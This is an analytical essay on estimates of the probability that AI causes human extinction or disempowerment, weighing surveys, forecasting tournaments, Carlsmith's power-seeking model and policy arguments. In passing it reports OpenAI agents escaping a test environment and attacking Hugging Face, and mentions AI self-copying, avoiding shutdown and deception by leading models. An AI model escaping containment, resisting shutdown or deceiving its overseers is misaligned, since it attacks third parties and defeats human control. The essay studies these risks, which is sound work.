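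The 2023 survey drew 2,778 replies from about 20,000 invitations. The best-known question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A version limited to the next 100 years had a mean of 14.4%. A third version, which counted only cases where the outcome happened because humans could not control advanced AI, had a median of 10%. Those cases are a subset of the ones in the first question, so their true probability can't be higher. Different people answered each version, so chance may explain part of the difference, but naming a vivid cause seems to have raised the estimates.

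AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied, down from 17% in 2022. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. On the question without a deadline, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

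"Half of AI researchers" means about 760 people, or 4% of those invited. Nobody knows whether the people who didn't reply are more or less worried than those who did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined the 2023 survey because many of its questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the averages are too high. But Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, and some of them have given high figures.

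Researchers can give extinction a substantial probability and still worry more about other harms. In a different study, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. In the 2024 survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

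Language models agree with one another much more than researchers do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and their answers clustered around 10%. Kauk warns that the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes the published surveys. Their agreement is therefore very weak evidence about the actual risk, just as agreement between asteroid-monitoring teams counts for less when they share observations.

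### One set of answers, several headlines

Suppose that ten researchers give these probabilities: 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. A journalist could report the answers in any of these ways:

| Summary | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | Researchers see a 1 in 20 chance of AI catastrophe |
| Mean | 16% | Researchers put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1 in 6 |
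| Share who say at least 10% | 40% | Four in ten researchers see a serious risk of catastrophe |
| Geometric mean | 2.8% | Risk of AI catastrophe is below 3%, researchers say |

All four summaries are accurate. The mean depends mostly on the two most worried people, who contribute 120 of the 163 percentage points in the total. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten numbers multiplied together, gives the very low answers much more influence. If the person who said 0.01% had said 0.0001%, the geometric mean would fall to 1.8%, but the median and the 40% would stay the same.

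These invented answers resemble the real ones from 2023, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents that year gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

The choice of summary also affects how the trend looks. Between 2023 and 2024 the median doubled, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few more people answer 10% or more. In 2024, 51% of answers were 10% or above, so the median had only just reached that level. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried, but the doubled median overstates the change.

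Headlines can also omit part of the question. Gizmodo reported that leading AI scientists saw a 5% chance that AI would become uncontrollable and "wipe out humanity". The question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and the 5% was the median of widely scattered answers rather than a consensus.

### Tournaments and panels

People filling in a long questionnaire may spend only seconds on each probability. To get more considered answers, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting short-term events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants discussed the threats for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments.

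The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 48. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one. That ratio is less informative than the quartiles because it depends so heavily on one person's very small estimate.

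Karger and colleagues found that the experts and superforecasters in their forecasting tournament did not materially change each other's views. The AI experts' figures also come from a small, unusual group. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, and about half of all the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have cared about the subject more than most.

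FRI now runs a standing panel, known as LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers 339 experts and attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between them. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, FRI asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, a threshold it had also used in the tournament. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives the new medians:

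| Median probability of an AI catastrophe by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts appear to have become much less worried about the risk by 2100, but FRI recruited a broader group for the panel, and some members, such as economists, may never have thought much about extinction. The superforecasters are a better comparison, though they too may be different people. Their probability of catastrophe by 2030 rose tenfold, although by 2026 only about half as much time remained for it to happen.

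In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked for forecasts under different assumptions about progress. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI remains only a capable assistant, and at 10% if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI described this as a fivefold increase. The Bloomberg article said that assuming rapid progress roughly doubled the odds, which is also right relative to the unconditional 5%. The forecast risk by 2030 is more than twelve times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, at 1% compared with 0.08%.

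FRI has itself misinterpreted the answers to a survey question. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses the error. The question asked what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the description of AI progress, but the text of FRI's report treated the answer as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose everyone is certain that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the other 80% something slower. The average answer is then 20%, although nobody has said that rapid progress has a 20% chance of happening.

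### Numbers built from arguments

Some philosophers have tried to explain how they reached their probabilities. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord of Oxford University put the chance that AI not aligned with human values causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 10. He defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He started from a roughly even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly every task by then, so his estimate implies a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if it does. His figure for asteroids and comets was 1 in a million.

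Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the problem more finely in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of each of six steps by 2070, on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
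| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. The method resembles Rasmussen's event trees for reactors, but Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves, while Carlsmith had only his own judgement at every step.

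Small differences in the probability of each step compound into large differences in the total. Someone who lowers each of the first five probabilities by 10 to 15 points (to 50%, 70%, 25%, 50% and 25%) gets a total of 1%, while someone who raises them by the same amounts gets 17%. Neither would seem to disagree much with Carlsmith about any one step. His reviewers disagreed more than that: David Thorstad, a philosopher, estimated 0.00002%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, estimated 65%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes that Carlsmith's own estimate ended up above 10%.

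A common objection is that people hesitate to put any step near 100%, so longer lists of steps tend to produce lower estimates. A list that describes only one path to catastrophe also leaves out the others. But critics can dispute the probability of a specific step in Carlsmith's estimate, which they can't do with an unexplained "about 10%".

### Figures from prominent people

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's probabilities as of August 2025:

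| Person | Background | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI safety theorist | Over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks | AI safety researcher | Over 80% |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy | 50% |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | 46% |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
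| Yoshua Bengio | Deep-learning pioneer | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep-learning pioneer | 10–20% |
| Vitalik Buterin | Co-founder of Ethereum | 10% |
| Yann LeCun | Deep-learning pioneer | Under 0.01% |

Lists like this one put answers to different questions in one column. In 2023 Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. For the same period, he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans would die. The list includes only the 46%, his highest and broadest estimate, so an official who wanted his estimate of mass death would need the 20% figure instead.

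The list puts LeCun's estimate below 0.01%. He has declined to give an exact figure, but has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. The National Research Council estimates that a 10-kilometre asteroid strikes about once in 100 million years, which is a one in a million chance per century. His remark therefore implies a probability below 0.0001%, a hundredth of the list's ceiling.

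In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed and put the chance of human extinction at more than 10% "within the next decade", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The summary above the article changed this to "this decade". Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), which criticizes such figures for sounding more scientific than they are, also took it to mean extinction by 2030. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, so both versions leave out more than half of the period he meant.

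*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and nobody coordinates a slowdown. Like the 510,000 deaths in Report 9, Williams's estimate is a projection for a world in which nobody acts. If he thought such action had an even chance of happening and would remove the danger completely, his overall probability would be 35%.

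Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the probability at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He and Irving also appear in video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented.

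Christiano gave no new number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This may well be a graver warning than the 46%, since the danger is nearer, but without a number it can't be included in a table of probabilities.

### Why the estimates differ

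Much of the spread comes from the choice of outcome. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was four times as likely as extinction. Lower thresholds give much higher figures. The experts on FRI's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the superforecasters gave 70%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if business continues as usual. Examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, an amount that Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded.

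Estimates of the same outcome can vary widely with the wording of the question. Alongside its tournament, FRI asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Wording also affects researchers' answers. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, their median date for an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. Their median date for an even chance that every occupation is automated was 2098, although the two questions are nearly equivalent.

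Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes this partly to the audience having chosen to come. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question. Among 59 people at a 2026 meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

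The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed a study to find out what else divides people. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants argued for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the experts in the concerned group. FRI chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between their views doesn't measure how far apart experts normally are.

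Both sides estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse in which the world's economy or population stays tiny for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not count, though it would count in the AI Impacts surveys. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

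The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for their disagreement. FRI also found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned this, noting that the concerned group's own summary began with the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' version left this out.

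FRI asked the groups to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of participants. This is not very surprising, because if the two sides had known of a near-term question that would settle most of the matter, they would already have disagreed less.

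The sceptics and the concerned group differed a great deal over timing but less over long-run risk. The sceptics put the chance that AI would exceed human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance.

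The sceptics and the concerned group also started from different reference classes. The sceptics reasoned from history in general, in which the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the arrival of more intelligent species, pointing out that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents. Neither class obviously fits AI, and there is not yet enough evidence to make such different priors converge. The sceptics also had less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

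Forum readers disagreed about what that last difference shows. One argued that people who predict a break with precedent have to rely on theory, because by definition precedent doesn't support their prediction. Another replied that this doesn't make the theory any more likely to be true, and that an argument is probably weak if it doesn't persuade people with a good forecasting record. The reply seems right as a general rule, but superforecasters earned their record on short-term questions, where predicting slow change is usually correct.

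Newer forecasts suggest that superforecasters and experts no longer disagree mainly about the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters now expect human-level AI slightly earlier than experts do, with a median of 2047. They also expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts' date. Yet their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is half the experts'. In written comments, panel members disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed 10% of humanity. Some also attributed more of the total risk to AI because they thought it would play a part in almost any future catastrophe.

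The sceptics in the 2023 study said that real demonstrations of danger would persuade them more than theory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and about 700 of them took part. This is perhaps the closest thing so far to such a demonstration, but the latest panel forecasts on catastrophe and the AI Impacts answers predate it. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October, after the attack. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Cybernews asked how plausible the risk was, not how probable, so its results can't be used to measure whether anyone's p(doom) has changed.

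FRI has checked the tournament participants' short-term predictions against events, but the results don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Among the experts, it found no meaningful relationship between accuracy and long-term estimates of risk, and the concerned and the sceptical had made very similar predictions about the near future. Most of the questions from the 2023 study will have answers in 2030, but FRI doesn't know how much accuracy on those questions should increase trust in forecasts for 2100.

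## Can governments justify acting on expert probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think that officials should set aside the published probabilities of AI catastrophe. They made their case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They had no objection to forecasting as research, or to companies using the results. Their argument concerned governments only:

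1. A government must be able to justify costly rules to the people who bear the cost. If a rule depends on a probability, someone must be able to explain that probability.
2. Nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from AI by counting past cases, because there is no suitable reference class.
3. Nobody can calculate it from a reliable theory either, as scientists can for asteroid impacts.
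4. The published figures are therefore personal judgements, and they differ by factors of a hundred or more.
5. Nobody can tell whose judgement to trust, because no scoring method can measure forecasters' skill at predicting rare or unique events.
6. So the figures should not inform policy.

A critic can avoid the conclusion only by justifying one of the figures or by giving a reason why governments may use figures they can't justify.

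### Does a rule need a probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a principle of liberal democracy, that a government may not restrict what people do because of a disputed belief which others could reasonably refuse to accept. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers and companies that use these models would lose a great deal and would want to know the reason for the restriction.

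In 2025 they extended the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They cite California's proposed AI safety law, which united its opponents in 2024. Some opponents were companies protecting themselves. Others were scholars and campaigners who, in the two authors' experience, mostly thought the state was overstepping its authority by acting on reasons that convinced only people who already shared its assumptions.

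The principle seems sound, but the justification it requires need not be a number. The World Health Organization had no probability to cite when it declared COVID-19 an emergency. One reader of AI as Normal Technology asked what would happen if many national security specialists put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in 2025 at 5%. No reference class or model would support the figure, yet nobody would advise ministers to ignore it. That is probably true, though ministers would act mainly on the specialists' reasons and treat the 5% as a measure of how worried the specialists were.

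The principle also covers only some policies. Paying for research restricts nobody, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts need less justification when the stakes are lower. And it puts the whole burden of proof on those who want restrictions, although people whom an AI disaster would kill could reasonably reject the belief that AI is safe. Liberal states usually do expect those who want a restriction to justify it, but less so when an activity endangers bystanders. Kent, for example, wanted independent experts to check that a collider experiment met an agreed safety limit before it went ahead.

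### Past cases and theories

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of a reference class, a set of comparable past events, as a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer estimating the risk of a car accident might get a result 20% different by choosing another set of past drivers. For political events the choice is harder. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. They think the problem is far worse for extinction from AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of them bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

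Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She argued that many of the gravest risks have no clear reference class, but that people still make useful forecasts about them. On 15 December 2021, when *Foreign Policy* thought Russia would probably not attack Ukraine, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast rose to 45% by 28 January and reached 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

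This is a single success, chosen by someone who works for the site. Her example shows that forecasters may know something even when they cannot point to a correct reference class. It doesn't show that they know anything about extinction, because wars have many precedents and this question had an answer within eleven weeks.

Others have proposed reference classes for AI. One reader suggested encounters between societies with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. In a discussion under *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a participant argued that superintelligent AI is more likely to arrive in a decade when progress has already been surprising and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously than in a random decade. Both ideas are reasonable, but a sceptic can also reasonably reject them, as happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's study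 of sceptics and concerned participants. Nobody has found a class that both groups accept.

On theory, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids, whose impact rate scientists can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts. This slightly overstates what astronomers know, because their estimates of how large an asteroid must be to ruin harvests worldwide are uncertain by several kilometres. But for AI, researchers lack even a basic rate. Several have tried to predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the astronomers' assumptions, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of such a system. Hickman offers no theory that would fill the gap.

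Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also contrast the asteroid 2024 YR4 with nuclear war. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed which. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, further observation probably won't show in advance whether war will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and research could establish this. They put both the asteroid and catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, in this category.

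Yet space agencies acted on the asteroid 2024 YR4, so a risk that is speculative in this sense can still justify official action, particularly cheap action that reveals more about the risk. AI is harder in one respect, because researchers do not agree on what evidence would settle the question, whereas astronomers knew which observations would show whether the asteroid would hit Earth.

### What a judgement is worth

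Scott Alexander defended probabilities for one-off events earlier in 2024, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If space engineers say that a Mars landing by 2050 is "unlikely", he argues, their listeners have to guess whether they mean 5% or 25%, and some would plan differently for each. He adds that people who often use probabilities tend to be well calibrated, so things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Over many questions, an oil trader who relied on a good forecasting team's estimates, such as a 17% chance of a presidential impeachment, would do better than one who picked numbers at random.

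Narayanan and Kapoor cite this post and largely agree with it, but they object to using such numbers to make policy, and part of Alexander's defence supports their objection. He points out that a fair coin, a coin with an unknown bias and a process about which you know nothing all get a probability of 50%. The number expresses the balance between outcomes, and listeners who want to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask. That works in conversation, but an official who has to defend a rule in public will certainly be asked, and for AI she will have little evidence to cite.

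Alexander also says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%, and that people find this absurd only because they do know relevant things, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But the 50% depends on how the possible outcomes are divided. Someone who divided them into extinction, a takeover with survivors, and neither would start by giving each a one-third chance.

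Hickman makes a different argument, that numbers show what would change people's minds. Suppose you put the risk from AI at one in a million and I put it at 10%. You also see a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and I see an 80% chance. If the attack happened, you might raise your estimate of the risk to one in a thousand, while I might raise mine only to 10.2%, because I already expected the attack.

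Her example contains a mistake that rather supports her point. If you think the attack has a 1% chance, and would put the risk at one in a thousand after it, your estimate now must be at least one in 100,000, so it can't be one in a million. Nobody could have found this inconsistency if both people had said "very unlikely". Numbers let critics check whether a person's beliefs are consistent, although consistent beliefs can still be wrong.

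Narayanan and Kapoor reply that officials don't use the numbers with this kind of care. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts when she called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

They also suspect that the figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about extinction. They mention reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk but set them aside, because they think the people who want restrictions have to prove their case. But bias could also make the estimates too low, since some researchers may be reluctant to think badly of their own field, as one reader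 pointed out. An Indian Express columnist observes in *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* (September 2026) that the company leaders who issue warnings also have commercial interests in the rules.

### Can a track record expose an exaggerator?

A forecaster's past accuracy might justify a forecast that nobody can explain. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that this justification fails for rare events.

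Forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one in a million risk a probability of 1%. The two judge different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. How many forecasts must each make before there is a 95% chance that F has the better average score?

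Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell F from G by their scores. G never gives a probability below 0.01, so the two differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is lower than that. On those events F's average advantage is about 0.01, which makes its advantage across all events about 0.0001. Each forecaster's average score also varies with luck, and this variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so reducing it to 0.0001 takes about 100 million forecasts. Their estimate leaves out constant factors, and restoring them gives about two billion (author's arithmetic). With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, their estimate is about a trillion.

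The conclusion that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates very small risks is too strong, because it depends on comparing two forecasters who judge different events. Most of the variation in their scores then comes from whether each got easy or hard questions. If both answer the same questions, as people in a forecasting tournament do, most of that variation cancels out.

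The number needed can be calculated for the same F and G (author's arithmetic), assuming the events' true probability p is spread evenly between 0 and 1%.

- When an event does not happen, F's score beats G's by about ε − p.
- When it does happen, F's score falls short by ln(ε/p).
- F's average advantage at a given p is therefore about (ε − p) − p × ln(ε/p). Averaged over all values of p from 0 to ε, this comes to ε/4, or 0.0025 per event.
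- The variance of the difference is also about ε/4, so its standard deviation is 0.05 per event.
- Over N events the total advantage is 0.0025 × N and its standard deviation is 0.05 × √N. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the first must be 1.645 times the second, so √N = 1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025 = 32.9, and N is about 1,100.

The normal approximation in the last step slightly underestimates the number of questions needed, because F loses rarely but heavily. Allowing for this raises the number to nearly 1,400. With the Brier score, F and G need roughly a thousand. If the events are spread over the whole range from 0 to 100%, as in the original version, only one in a hundred is informative, so F and G would need 110,000 to 140,000 shared questions, which is still far fewer than two billion.

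This test still can't check forecasts of extinction. Somebody would have to write about 1,100 independent questions on unlikely events that will soon either happen or not. Only about six of those events would happen, so the result would depend on a few surprises. Smaller exaggerations take more events to catch, about 30,000 for someone who says one in 10,000 when the truth is one in a million. Real forecasters, unlike F, also don't know the true probabilities.

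The test would also miss the biases that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, which are specific to AI. A forecaster could judge earthquakes, coups and plane crashes perfectly and still have absorbed an inflated view of AI from friends and colleagues. The test could reveal a general habit of rounding small risks up, which would be worth knowing, since members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction when they answered in odds than in percentages.

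Narayanan and Kapoor raise another problem with scoring. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so one who is unsure has a reason to report the high end of her range. They qualify this in a footnote, because she actually gets the best expected score by reporting the average of her range, weighted by probability. Suppose she is 90% sure that a risk is one in a million and 10% sure that it is 5%. The average is 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the value she thinks most likely. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median is closer to what people mean by a true belief. But for an official who wants to know the expected loss, 0.5% is the correct figure, because most of that loss comes from the possibility that the risk is 5%.

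### Unreliable figures don't show that the risk is low

Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay by advising governments to reject policies that restrict AI development, which they consider unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). In the comments on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how anyone can state confidently that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful if the forecasts are unreliable and there is no good reference class. He was not arguing for restrictions either. He agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought that these policies should also help if the risk is high.

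The best reply is that officials who disregard every estimate must also disregard the low ones, which leaves them with no number rather than a small one. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a rough scale. They wrote that Khan's 15% estimate was about a thousand times too high for a self-described techno-optimist, which puts the limit for optimists near 0.015%.

In their 2025 paper, they try to supply the missing reasons. They argue that companies give a system important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones, so a machine that took commands absurdly literally would never be trusted with them. They acknowledge that a deceptive system could behave well until it had power, and that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard this as an engineering problem. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*,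 Narayanan called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad people study them. He expects bottlenecks to spread AI's effects over decades. These arguments are serious, but they are judgements about an unprecedented technology, and reasonable people reject them too.

Whether a government needs a more precise estimate depends on the decision. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion a year and cut the risk of human extinction by a fifth, and the government values a life at $5 million. Eight billion lives are worth $40,000 trillion, so the rule is worth its cost if the risk is above about one in 800,000 a year (author's arithmetic). The superforecasters' 2022 median estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is roughly one in 20,000 a year, 40 times that threshold. On these assumptions, a superforecaster at the median and someone who gives a 50% chance of doom should both support the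 rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations like this because, when the possible loss is enormous, almost any guess at its probability would justify action. They compare it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists. The comparison fits arguments that count trillions of future lives or rely on a one in a trillion chance. It fits a 0.38% chance much less well, since people insure their houses against risks of that size.

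The weaker assumption is that the rule cuts the risk by a fifth. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, the same arithmetic gives an equally strong case against the rule. They say in the 2025 paper that the effects of each policy are uncertain in direction as well as size. So the most important question for an official may be what the rule would do, and she can't answer it from a p(doom).

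Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter on AI Snake Oil, made a related point. Astronomers estimate the chance of an impact assuming nobody deflects the asteroid, and climate scientists can describe a world that makes no effort to cut emissions. He thought AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. He concluded that probabilities are entirely useless here, which goes too far. Forecasters could give one probability with a proposed rule and one without it, as Williams of OpenAI partly did when he put the risk at 70% if governments don't regulate. These would still be judgements, but they would bear on whether to adopt the rule.

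### Policies that hold across a range of estimates

If the probability can't be settled, governments can look for policies that work whatever it is. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 paper calls this robustness, and recommends preparing to limit the damage from shocks, which they call resilience. They sort the measures into four groups:

| Group | Examples | If AI is a normal technology | If AI becomes superintelligent |
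|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society | A free press, fair labour markets | Helps | Helps |
| Building capacity | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government | Helps | Helps |
| Warning and defence | Incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, better cyber defences | Helps | Helps |
| Spreading AI widely | Open models, more competition, several regulators | Helps | May make AI harder to control |

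The first three groups of policies should appeal to almost everyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor hope for consensus on them. But these policies offer less to an official who believes the high estimates. A reporting rule helps whether the risk is 0.01% or 50%, but it would be a weak response to a 50% risk. Robust policies tend to be modest, because drastic measures are hard to defend if the danger turns out to be small.

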